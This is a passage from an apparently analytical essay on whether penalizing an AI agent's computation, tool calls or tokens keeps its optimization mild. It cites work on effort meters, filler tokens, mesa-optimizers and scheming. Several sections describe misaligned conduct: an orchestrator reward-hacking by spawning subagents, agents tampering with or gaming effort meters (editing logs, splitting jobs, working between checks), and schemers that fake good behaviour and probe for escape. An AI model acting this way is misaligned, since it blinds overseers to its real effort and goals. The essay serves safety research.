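Counting calls also ignores how much work each call involves, so one request to a model that works for an hour counts as less than five quick searches. If both produce the right answer, the training favours the long request. A second version of the method compares each attempt with the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question. *CARE-PO* (2026), a later proposal for controlling tool use, observes that this standard drifts as the model changes. If the model learned to pack all its work into one call, the standard would become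 one call.

The size of the penalty matters here as it did for robots. *Act Wisely* (2026) tested several weights for tool efficiency when training models that handle images and text. A weight of 0.10 improved performance over training for accuracy alone, and 0.15 improved it further, but at 0.20 performance fell on every benchmark. The paper suggests that the models stopped using tools on hard tasks that needed them. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it learns when they help, much as the simulated car learned to stand still. It also warns that a small fixed budget can cut off a valid attempt at a complex problem. *AdaTIR* (2026) tries to avoid such failures by keeping the efficiency penalty smaller than the reward for accuracy.

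### Swarms that reward delegation

Some developers reward delegation instead of penalizing it. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that can split a task among subagents working at the same time. During training, developers updated only the main agent, called the orchestrator, and kept the subagents fixed. They limited its effort using a measure called critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t).

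Here t numbers the stages of the task, S_main,t is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, and S_sub,i,t is the number subagent i takes in that stage. Among the subagents, only the one that takes the most steps in each stage counts.

A limit on critical steps restricts how long a task takes, but not how much work goes into it. Suppose a task takes a single agent 2,000 steps, all of them critical. If the agent instead uses one step to divide the work equally among 100 subagents running in parallel, each takes 20 steps. The task then takes only 21 critical steps, although the system takes 2,001 steps in total. Using 200 subagents for 20 steps each would double the work without changing the number of critical steps.

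The developers wanted the swarm's speed. In broad searches, it was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But early in training, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so the developers added a reward for creating subagents. This encouraged a new kind of reward hacking, in which the orchestrator started many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. To counter this, the developers also rewarded subtasks that subagents finished, and they gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero.

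Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a later version, K2.6, that can direct up to 300 subagents through as many as 4,000 steps while the main agent oversees 15. An effort penalty on those 15 steps would miss nearly all the work. The developers could count that work by adding up every subagent's steps, since their own software starts the subagents. But if a subagent used an outside service, the total would count the request as one step, however much work the service did.

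## Measuring the effort of an agent that is part of its environment

Instead of counting steps, designers could measure an agent's effort by its operations, running time or energy use. The choice matters because the agent loses score only for work that the measure includes.

### One chess move in different units

A chess program might have 32 legal moves, only one of which wins. It could find that move by searching 10 million positions, at 1,000 operations per position, on a processor that performs a billion operations per second and draws 10 watts. It could also run the same search on 100 of these processors, or on a newer processor that is ten times as fast and draws the same power. Or it could look up the move in a table that someone computed earlier, as chess programs do for endings with seven or fewer pieces.

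| Method | Running time | Operations | Energy | Positions examined | Bits of optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on one processor | 10 s | 10 billion | 100 J | 10 million | 5 |
| Search on 100 processors | 0.1 s | 10 billion | 100 J | 10 million | 5 |
| Search on a newer processor | 1 s | 10 billion | 10 J | 10 million | 5 |
| Lookup in a stored table | 0.000001 s | 1,000 | 0.00001 J | 1 | 5 |

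Running time measures how long people wait for the agent's move. It is a poor measure of how much computation the agent did, because 100 processors can finish the same search in a hundredth of the time. A time penalty would also penalize an agent for waiting while its paint dries.

Counting operations avoids both problems, but the lookup produces the same winning move with a ten-millionth of the operations. The count can also be high when the agent is doing nothing extreme. An agent asked for a trillion digits of π will carry out an enormous number of operations without looking for a clever plan.

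Search steps, here the positions examined, are the closest equivalent to the draws in the slot-machine problem. They measure how widely the agent searched, but an agent with a good enough search method may find an extreme plan in a single step. A neural network may also have no list of candidates to count.

Energy use covers both physical action and computation, and an ordinary electricity meter can measure it. But it doesn't reliably track the amount of computation, since a newer processor can run the same search on a tenth of the energy. It is also a poor measure of how consequential an action is. Sending a message that starts a war takes hardly any energy, while boiling a litre of water takes several times as much as a phone uses in a day.

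Entropy is a measure of disorder, and every irreversible physical process produces some. A commenter on *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests penalizing the use of negentropy, the usable order that such processes consume, so that the system would be "genuinely bounded". For an ordinary computer, the entropy produced is roughly its waste heat divided by the temperature, so at a constant temperature this measure would rank programs in the same order as energy use. It would be badly misleading in an example from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows its current position. Forcing the switch into the right position requires getting rid of only one bit of entropy, for instance by releasing one photon of waste heat.

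### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky's own proposal in that post measures results instead of effort. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. Then find the probability p that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have happened without any optimization. The agent's optimization power, in bits, is

log₂(1/p).

If eight outcomes are equally likely and the agent achieves its second favourite, p is 2/8 and the power is 2 bits. In the chess example, a random move has a 1 in 32 chance of winning, so every method scores 5 bits, including the lookup.

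Measuring optimization in bits can therefore detect an extreme choice even if it took little effort. If the outcomes are plans, choosing one from the top 0.1% counts as at least 10 bits, whether the agent examined 1,000 plans or already knew where to look. One reader of Yudkowsky's post distinguishes power, which an observer can judge from results, from effort, which depends on how the agent searches.

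The measure works less well for the pink car. If the agent scores 1 for at least one pink car and 0 otherwise, an outcome with one pink car and an outcome with galaxies full of them rank equally and get the same number of bits. Ranking plans by their probability of success would separate the two cases, because plans with a 0.9999 chance of success are probably much rarer than plans with a 0.999 chance. But someone would then have to assign each plan a prior probability.

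*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposals that depend on a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Choosing this default is hard. A commenter there points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically". The commenter also imagines two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the agent's standards and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits of optimization. That is a flaw in a measure of effort, though it may be an advantage in a penalty meant to discourage extreme outcomes.

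Yudkowsky's formula also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines two ways to include this. One gives a result that depends on the worst possible outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. In the other, an action's extra bits equal its extra expected score, so multiplying every score by ten multiplies the extra bits by ten. The paper ends without a satisfactory measure.

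Even a perfect count of bits would have the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty, because choosing at random from the best fraction q of plans produces a KL divergence of log₂(1/q) bits. If scores are heavy-tailed, the most extreme plans still have the highest score per bit.

### How much thinking a kilowatt-hour allows

An energy cap looks like a physical limit on thinking, and in principle physics does set one for ordinary computers. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least

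kT · ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so it allows about 10²⁷ erasures.

Real chips are far from this limit. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws 1,000 watts, roughly typical of recent AI chips, performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour. Even if each operation erases 1,000 bits, the physical limit would allow more than 300,000 times as many operations per kilowatt-hour.

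A cap of one kilowatt-hour fixes how much an agent can think only if its hardware stays the same. If the cap allows five draws in the slot-machine problem, the agent has about a 0.5% chance of finding a plan from the top 0.1%. On chips that are 100 times as efficient, the same cap allows 500 draws, and the chance rises to 39%. Better algorithms could have the same effect.

Landauer's limit doesn't strictly bound thinking either, because it applies only to erasing information. A computer that never erased any information could in principle use less energy. The limit also falls with temperature. In deep space, at about 3 kelvin, a kilowatt-hour would allow 100 times as many erasures as in a warm room. On Earth, the energy needed for refrigeration would cancel that gain.

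### Where the agent's thinking begins and ends

Any measure of an agent's effort also has to cover the right things. Demski and Garrabrant compare a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, with an agent made of the same kind of parts as the world around it. It would be easy to tell the player's thinking from the game, but there is no such clean boundary between the embedded agent's thinking and its environment.

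AIXI, the best-known theoretical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its own reasoning takes place outside the environment, and no computer could carry it out. Nothing in the environment corresponds to this reasoning, so AIXI's reward can't include a penalty for thinking. Kinniment notes that this is why efficient-thinking penalties apply only to embedded agents.

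An embedded agent can use almost any object as part of its thinking. An agent designing a wing could simulate the airflow, which might take 10¹⁸ operations, or put a model of the wing in a wind tunnel and read the result off a gauge. Both methods answer the same question, but a count of operations leaves out the wind tunnel. Counting energy would include the tunnel's fan, but would also require a rule for which energy to count. For example, an agent that opens the gates of a dam uses a little electricity and releases an enormous amount of energy from the water.

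An agent's effort is also ambiguous when the agent has copies. Demski and Garrabrant describe two identical agents with the same experiences, each of which might think it controls both agents' actions or only its own. If both run the same calculation, designers could penalize each agent for one calculation or for two.

Designers may want to penalize only deliberation, so that the agent stops searching early but still carries out its chosen plan properly. Kinniment expects any real penalty to cover both deliberation and execution, which could make the right penalty hard to set. At a penalty of 0.02 per unit of computation, a careful plan that scores 0.95 and takes ten units to carry out has a net score of 0.75. A crude plan that scores 0.80 and takes one unit has a net score of 0.78, so the agent prefers it. If mildness requires a high penalty, the agent may therefore do its work badly. Kinniment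 suggests designing systems so that all plans take little computation to carry out, or about the same amount as each other. That might work for an agent that prints a single answer, but it would be hard to arrange for one that drives a car.

In some tasks, there is hardly any distinction between thinking and acting. An agent that has to open a lock with 1,000 combinations could work out the right one from clues, which looks like thinking, or try them all, which looks like acting. Either way, it is searching through the same 1,000 possibilities.

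Computation done before the task is another difficulty, and Kinniment leaves open how to treat the computation used in training. Yudkowsky observes that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a single piece of optimization from its programmers' point of view, although the machine had to optimize every game separately. If the effort of training is spread over later uses, the amount assigned to each use depends on how many there are. Suppose training takes 10²⁵ operations and answering a question takes 10¹⁵. Including training doubles the total for each answer if the system answers ten billion questions, but makes it about 10,000 times as large if the system answers a million.

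Penalizing an agent for the computation used in its past training wouldn't influence its choices, because the penalty would lower the score of every plan equally, including the plan of doing nothing. Future preparation is different because the agent can still choose whether to do it. If the penalty counts computation only during tasks, the agent can compute tables between tasks without being penalized. If it counts all computation, the agent is penalized once for computing a table and can then use it indefinitely. For example, an agent that worked out last year how to seize a power station can recall the plan today with almost no computation.

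### Whether a task has a necessary minimum

Designers could try to penalize the agent only for computation beyond what its task requires. But they would need to know the minimum the task requires, and some tasks have no such minimum.

In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program. His speedup theorem applies to any computable speedup, such as cutting t steps to log₂ t. For each speedup, there is a computable function f, with only yes-or-no answers, for which every program can be replaced by another that achieves at least that speedup on all but a finite number of inputs. With the logarithmic speedup, if the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a large enough input, the second takes at most 1,000. A third program speeds up the second in the same way, and so on without end.

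Blum constructed these functions for the proof, and many ordinary tasks do have a minimum. Sorting n items by comparing pairs takes at least about n · log₂ n comparisons in the worst case when n is large. But because of the theorem, no general rule can give every computable task a least amount of computation and penalize the excess. For many practical problems, such as factoring large numbers, nobody knows the minimum.

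Since each speedup can fail on a finite number of inputs, the theorem doesn't apply to a single question. A single question does have a minimum, but it is close to zero because some program just prints the right answer. An agent that works out the answer seems wasteful by comparison. Designers could instead use the least computation that any known method needs, but that figure changes whenever someone finds a better method.

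### Tampering with the meter

The meter for an embedded agent's effort is part of the agent's environment, so the agent may be able to change it. For example, the agent could edit the log, slow the clock that times it, or replace the program that adds up the total.

The agent could also exploit the meter without altering it. If the meter rounds each job down to a whole number of units, the agent can split 900 units of work into 1,000 jobs of 0.9 units each, and the meter will record zero. If the meter checks the processor once a second, the agent can work between checks. The agent doesn't need to understand the meter to learn such habits, because training reinforces any behavior that lowers the recorded effort while keeping the reward for the task.

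If the score depended on the computation itself, the agent would have no reason to falsify the reading. But designers would then have to define computation precisely enough to cover the wind tunnel and the stored table, because the agent could use anything the definition left out without penalty.

Using two different meters makes tampering harder. An operator could record both the operations on each chip and the electricity entering the building. Hidden computation on those chips would still draw power, so the agent would have to falsify both records and keep them consistent with each other.

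### Tokens as a measure of computation

Developers of language models often measure effort in tokens, since their software already counts them. For a given model, the token count is a reasonable first estimate of computation. Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) used for that token, plus some more to process the earlier text. But a token from a model that uses 37 billion parameters takes about 37 times as many operations as one from a model that uses a billion.

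Models also differ in how much they write. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) measured reasoning tokens for several models at different effort settings. The models' highest averages per trial ranged from 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for GPT-5.2. Claude's figure may be unusually low because Claude had helped write the test material, but GPT-5.2 also used about three times as many tokens as the next-highest model.

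The same problem arises when a company replaces one model with the next. *Exstill* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5, at medium effort, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a coding benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. A token cap just large enough for Sonnet to reach that score would therefore give Opus about four times as many tokens as it needed.

A token can also involve much more computation than its text suggests. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols such as dots. They gave models a question followed by filler and asked for an immediate answer, without written reasoning. On short chains of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy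 from 54% to 72%.

Accuracy on the equations nearly doubled with this filler, but a meter that measured only the model's output would not have counted the filler, because the researchers put it in the prompt. An agent that can choose which documents enter its prompt might gain extra computation in the same way.

To check that the model was using the filler positions to solve the equations, Brauer and colleagues copied its internal state at those positions from one set of equations into its run on another, which changed the answer in about 35% of cases. Filler before the question didn't help, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. Filler doesn't always help, since Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on questions about letters but not on addition.

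Earlier work had suggested that models needed special training to use filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler could match written reasoning on certain tasks, but only after small models had trained on suitable examples. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no such training.

A model can also write its own filler. When Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 examples and told it not to reason in words, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. A token count is a better measure of this effort than a person's reading of the text because it includes the dots, which look meaningless, but it doesn't measure how much each token contributed.

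Some computation produces no text. A model can reason in continuous hidden states, feeding its internal numbers directly into the next round of computation instead of first turning them into a word. Brauer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored intermediate results in latent tokens of this kind. A penalty on written tokens would not count those rounds and might encourage developers to replace text with them.

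Another way to measure effort is to look inside the model. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts "deep-thinking tokens". A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state after any layer into a prediction of the next token. If the prediction comes close to the final one only in roughly the last 15% of layers, the token counts as deep-thinking. Predictions of common words such as "and" often settle early, while the prediction of a number after an equals sign tends to settle late. The deep-thinking ratio is the proportion of deep-thinking tokens in an answer.

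Researchers tested eight versions of reasoning models on three sets of competition maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 answers per question. They sorted the answers into five groups by length or by deep-thinking ratio, and compared the groups' average accuracy. The average correlation with accuracy was −0.59 for length and 0.69 for the deep-thinking ratio. Longer answers were more accurate in only three of the 32 combinations of model and test, all with the same model at its lowest effort setting. Harder questions may explain part of the negative correlation between length and accuracy, since they tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

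Token counts can overstate useful thinking. For example, in one attempt at a geometry problem, a model wrote 27,724 tokens and got the answer wrong. In another, it wrote 3,725 tokens and got it right. The deep-thinking ratio was 13.9% for the wrong answer and 19.0% for the right one.

The ratio would be a poor measure of effort, though. The wrong answer still contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, compared with about 710 in the right one. Every token passes through all the layers, so a token that settles early takes about as many operations as one that settles late. Chen and colleagues tested the ratio against accuracy, not against the amount of computation. They found that setting a model to reason harder raised its accuracy but lowered its ratio, probably because the model spread the work over more tokens. A model penalized for a high ratio could lower it by adding easy words. TRACE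 wouldn't work as a measure of effort either, because it measures how much reasoning a model needs rather than how much it does.

### When a rough meter is enough

An effort meter doesn't have to be exact. If it records a tenth of the true effort, the agent behaves as if λ were set ten times too low. In the earlier example where each unit of energy cut the chance of failure by a factor of ten, that would raise the agent's effort from 2.4 units to 3.4. With slower returns, effort would rise from 9 units to about 31. Designers could correct such an error by watching the agent and raising λ.

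Uneven errors are more dangerous than uniform ones. If a meter records only a tenth of one kind of work but all of every other kind, the agent has a reason to shift as much work as possible to the undercounted kind. This can happen with filler in the prompt, tables computed between tasks, and requests to outside services.

An operator that owns all the hardware can close many of these gaps. Suppose an agent runs on chips in one room, with a 10-kilowatt power supply and no connection to any other computer. It can use at most 240 kilowatt-hours a day. If the chips perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour, the agent is limited to about 8.6 × 10²⁰ operations a day, however the software divides the work among subagents or labels its steps. The operator doesn't need a theory of what counts as thinking, because the limit covers everything in the room. Better chips would allow more operations,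 but this isn't a problem as long as the operator decides when to install them.

The operator could then run the agent on 1,000 ordinary tasks, record the electricity each one takes, and set the cap slightly above the highest figure. Counting tokens instead of electricity may be good enough if the model stays the same. In the comparison of models at different effort settings, no model's average number of reasoning tokens fell when its effort setting rose. *Exstill* reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, with about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

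A closed room suits only some tasks, since an agent that does research online or writes to customers needs an internet connection. Even in the closed room, a model that had learned an extreme plan in training could write it down using so little electricity that the meter would hardly register it.

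## Whether compute penalties select for efficient maximizers

Even if designers could measure an agent's effort accurately, a drop in effort wouldn't necessarily mean that the agent was optimizing more mildly. It might have become more efficient. An agent that loses score for effort has a reason to find methods that take less of it. Training can have the same effect on a model that has no information about the penalty, because it favours models that earn the most reward after the penalty is subtracted.

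### An agent that makes itself more efficient

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes several "drives", or tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a more efficient algorithm improves a system's performance forever. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists efficiency as one of four main drives and notes that an AI has finite time, space, matter, energy and computing power at any given moment.

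An agent therefore gains from efficiency even without a penalty, and an effort penalty increases the gain. In the earlier task, the chance of failure falls as 1/(1 + E), success is worth 1, and the penalty is 0.01 per unit of energy. The table shows what happens if the agent finds a method that does 4 or 100 times as much work per unit.

| Work per unit of energy | Energy used | Work done | Chance of failure | Net score |
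|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 19 | 5% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 1% | 0.98 |

With the best method, the meter's reading falls by almost nine tenths while the agent does eleven times as much work. Designers who watched only the meter would think the agent had become much milder. The agent would also be willing to put effort into finding the method. A search that took 100 units would add a penalty of 1, which the agent would recover after six tasks.

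Omohundro doubts that designers can stop a capable agent from improving itself. If they deny it access to its own code, it may build other agents to do the improved computations. It may also write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and improve those programs without changing its original code.

Omohundro acknowledges that an agent also has a reason to be careful about changing itself, since a change that subtly altered its goals might lead it to act against its present goals for the rest of its existence. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) challenges the assumption that self-improvement is likely. But some improvements put an agent's goals at much less risk than others. Building a more intelligent successor could easily change them, whereas replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one probably wouldn't. Small improvements also compound, so ten changes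 that each raise efficiency by 60% would together make the agent about 110 times as efficient.

### Two penalties that favour opposite designs

Training can make an agent more efficient even if the agent never changes its own code. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches through possible plans, rather than a model that follows heuristics (rules of thumb) that training has tuned. They expect this to depend partly on whether training penalizes description length (the number of bits needed to write the model down) or running time.

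Their example is a model that has to find its way through one long maze, either by storing the whole route or by searching for it. If the route has 10,000 left-or-right turns, storing it takes 10,000 bits. A general maze-searching program might take only 2,000 bits, but it might need a million steps to find the route, while a program that stores the route can read it out in 10,000.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps to run | A penalty on this favours it |
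|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | 10,000 | 10,000 | Running time |
| General search | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | Description length |

If training penalizes both program length and running time, the search program does better than the stored route when a bit of length loses more reward than about 124 steps of running time. A strong enough penalty on length could therefore produce a program that can solve any maze, even though training used only one. Researchers could test this prediction on small networks by moving a wall to block the route after training and checking whether the network finds another way through, which a search could do but a stored route could not.

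Search also becomes more useful as tasks become more varied. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimization in total, spread over N situations that each need a different policy. Building a model that can apply x bits of its own search in each situation takes f(x) bits of training, and the rest goes into tuning heuristics. The best amount of built-in search is the x that maximizes

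(P − f(x))/N + x.

If f(x) is 50x, for example, each bit of built-in search takes 50 bits away from tuning. With 10 situations, the model loses 5 bits of tuning in each to gain one bit of search, so heuristics are better. With 1,000 situations, it loses only 0.05 bits in each, so search is better. The break-even point is 50 situations. A running-time penalty equivalent to half a bit for each bit of search would raise the break-even point to 100, and a penalty of a full bit or more would make search worse than heuristics for any number of situations. An assistant that works for millions of people faces an enormous number of situations, so only a strong penalty would keep it from learning to search.

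The formula leaves out a lot, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model. They offered theoretical arguments instead of experiments partly because researchers had no precise general definition of an optimizer and could see little of what happens inside a neural network.

Ordinary training may put less pressure on models to search than the maze example suggests. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whatever method it has learned, so any search has to share that limited computation with the use of stored knowledge. In the forum discussion *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, participants consider the claim that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps, doesn't select much for search. One participant treats search as a matter of degree, since a network can compare a few options and rely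 on learned responses for everything else.

Hubinger and colleagues expect models that can save intermediate results to search more, because they have more time to finish a computation. A chain of thought lets a model save intermediate results, so a penalty on its length leaves the model less room to search.

A model that doesn't search may still choose extreme plans. In the slot-machine problem, a model that draws only from the top 1% of plans earns a net score of 0.975 at a penalty of 0.02 per draw, compared with 0.80 for ordinary search. Training with this penalty would favor that model even though it chooses a more extreme plan. The model needs little search because the search already happened during training, which a penalty on the model's running time doesn't cover.

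Running-time penalties have another drawback, and Hubinger and colleagues call them a "double-edged sword" because of it. A model that does search saves computation by aiming at an easy proxy for the training objective. They compare this with human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less thought and usually leads to the same behaviour. A penalty on running time could likewise favour a model that pursues a crude proxy, even if a model that pursued the training objective itself would perform better without the penalty.

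The penalty may also hide a bad goal instead of removing it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that could achieve its goal by a simple, harmless strategy or a complicated, harmful one. It behaves well until it has enough time to find the harmful strategy. A model trained to think briefly might therefore look mild, then stop being mild once it ran on faster hardware or found a better search method.

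### Whether a speed penalty rules out deception

The hope that penalizing computation will discourage deception goes back to a question the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked about Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates without loops, so its number of gates measures how much computation it does. Christiano had argued that selecting only for the simplest program could produce a deceptive one, and he asked whether selecting for the fastest could too. One reason to think it couldn't is that a deceptive program spends time on reasoning that an honest one can skip. Researchers call a preference for fast programs a speed prior.

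Hubinger, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), argues that even the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive. His argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on all of them works by learning. For each task, it searches for a good model and then runs it. The tasks might be of the form "classify this image according to this training data".
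2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the model it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into a single task that starts by picking one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same learning circuit, so it will sometimes run a deceptive model.

The argument works because a fast search doesn't necessarily find a fast model. Suppose the circuit can find a simple model in 1,000 operations and run it in 50, or find a faster model in a million operations and run it in 10. Finding and running the simple model takes 1,050 operations, compared with 1,000,010 for the faster one, so the smallest circuit uses the simple model. If simple models tend to be deceptive, choosing the smallest circuit doesn't protect against deceptive models.

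One commenter rejected the first step, expecting the smallest circuit to contain the finished policy rather than a search for one. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy directly, but that limitation doesn't apply to the smallest circuit, since by definition no smaller circuit exists. The same pressure that removes deception as a waste of computation should also remove the search.

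Hubinger replied that storing finished answers becomes impractical when there are many tasks. If each stored answer took 1,000 gates and a general learning circuit took a million, learning would need fewer gates for more than 1,000 tasks. His own example is finding the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped function, where following the slope downhill is probably faster than looking up the answer in an enormous table. The commenter agreed about the table but still expected good heuristics to be faster than learning.

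Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is or on the circuit doing any search. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task has a deceptive smallest circuit. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a set of tasks exists, which the proof doesn't address. Hubinger concludes that a penalty on running time can't guarantee safety alone but might be part of a solution.

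The debate also depends on what "fast" means. A circuit's size is its number of gates, while the delay before it answers depends on its depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output. An enormous lookup table or search can have many gates and still be shallow. For example, a circuit can score 1,048,576 plans at the same time and find the best one in 20 rounds of pairwise comparison. A penalty on delay alone would allow that search, while a penalty on the number of gates would discourage it.

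Carlsmith compares the extra computation a scheming model would need with the parameters it could save by having a simpler goal. He imagines a model that can carry out up to 10,000 computational steps in sequence for each input. If it takes ten steps to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term aim, it uses 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on earning reward. A schemer's goal can be simpler because many different long-term goals would give it a reason to do well in training. But a capable model already represents concepts such as honesty, so Carlsmith estimates that an honest goal needs at most a million extra parameters in a model with a trillion, or 0.0001% of the total. For training to favor the schemer, a given percentage saving in parameters would have to matter 1,000 times as much as the same percentage saving in computation.

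The estimate assumes that the model can't work on its task while it reasons about scheming, and that it has to repeat the reasoning for every input. A model that reasons in parallel, or remembers its conclusion, would lose less. But it would also have to keep checking whether it could escape, and developers can make that harder by setting traps. The developers may catch the model if it checks carelessly, but checking too carefully hurts its work and reduces its reward.

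Carlsmith warns that all these differences may be too small to affect training. How much space a model has for notes, or when developers stop training, could easily matter more than 0.1% of its computation. Developers could make the difference larger by putting models under more time pressure or limiting their computation. But he points out that some of these measures come close to using less capable models, which would reduce scheming anyway. In his full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), he estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if they produced a somewhat better-than-human model that had coherent goals and understood its situation.

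Even if a penalty on computation prevented scheming, the resulting model could still be a maximizer. Carlsmith compares schemers with models that want as much reward as possible on the current task. Those models avoid the computation that scheming requires, but he notes that they might still fake good behaviour or try to take control to get their reward.

### Whether maximizing is the simpler structure

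Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason to expect training to produce maximizers. They argue that pushing the world in some direction is "a simpler and more stable deep structure for planning" than pushing it a little. A robustly lazy agent, they say, has to push without pushing too much, avoid building anything that pushes harder, and avoid trying too hard to push by exactly the right amount. Each condition makes the agent more complicated and gives it another way to fail.

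A basic form of mildness, however, adds little to the length of a program. A maximizer that searches through a list keeps the best plan it has seen, while a satisficer stops at the first plan that meets a fixed threshold. The two programs are about equally long, so a penalty on description length barely distinguishes them, but a penalty on running time favours the satisficer. If one plan in five is acceptable, the satisficer examines five plans on average, while a maximizer with 1,000 plans to choose from examines all of them.

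Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accept this comparison, since their concern is whether the satisficer stays mild. The extra conditions are meant to keep it from building or becoming a maximizer, and they could make its description much longer. Checking whether everything it built was mild would also take more running time.

A trained model may have no single structure of either kind. Carlsmith describes a "messy" picture, in which an agent's apparent goals emerge from a jumble of heuristics and local values. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will be paid at the end. Carlsmith expects the brick-lover to stack better, since his tastes and habits all concern bricks, though he calls the argument speculative. If models are like this, training could produce thousands of separate habits that together make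 a model stop at the right point, without finding a short rule for mildness.

The evidence that training favours short rules is also unclear. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what counts as simple and how training selects for it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that human evolution had to specify the brain through DNA, which favoured compact designs. Present training methods adjust a network's parameters directly, without that constraint. Hubinger and colleagues still expect nearly all training methods to have some bias towards simplicity.

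Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about an AI that can cure cancer and that keeps reflecting and modifying itself, so messy models today wouldn't refute it. Such an AI might replace its mix of habits with something simpler. But they support the prediction mainly with what they call a recurring lesson of past research, which is weaker evidence than a proof or an experiment. Their argument gives designers a reason to doubt that mildness will last, but it doesn't show that penalizing computation makes maximizing more likely.

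### What a fixed cap allows as algorithms improve

Companies have commercial reasons to make their models efficient but little reason to make them mild. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that users don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests, and that developers profit from agents that work hard and persist. They also expect companies to want models to think better and more clearly.

Companies penalize computation because they pay for it, but they usually want the same results for less money. Wang, Qian and colleagues tested a tool-call penalty with that purpose. A developer with this aim will choose the largest penalty that doesn't reduce performance, which removes wasted effort but leaves the model just as good at raising its score. To make an agent mild, the penalty has to be large enough that the agent gives up some of the score it could have had.

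Better algorithms also weaken any fixed cap. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens for training. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and modelled a model's capability C as

C = k · ln F + b,

where F is the amount of computation used to train it, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of LLaMA, a family of open models, and got 0.168 on average. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

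exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Earlier work put the figure at about 3. The new estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mostly because the three LLaMA generations gave different values of k.

If the trend continued for three years, a fixed cap would allow 27 times as much effective computation at the lower central rate (3 × 3 × 3) and 216 times as much at the higher one (6 × 6 × 6). The table applies these figures to the slot-machine problem, starting from a cap that allows five draws.

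| Yearly improvement | Effective computation after three years | Draws allowed by the same cap | Chance of finding a plan from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 27 times | 135 | 13% |
| 6 | 216 times | 1,080 | 66% |
| 50 | 125,000 times | 625,000 | almost 100% |

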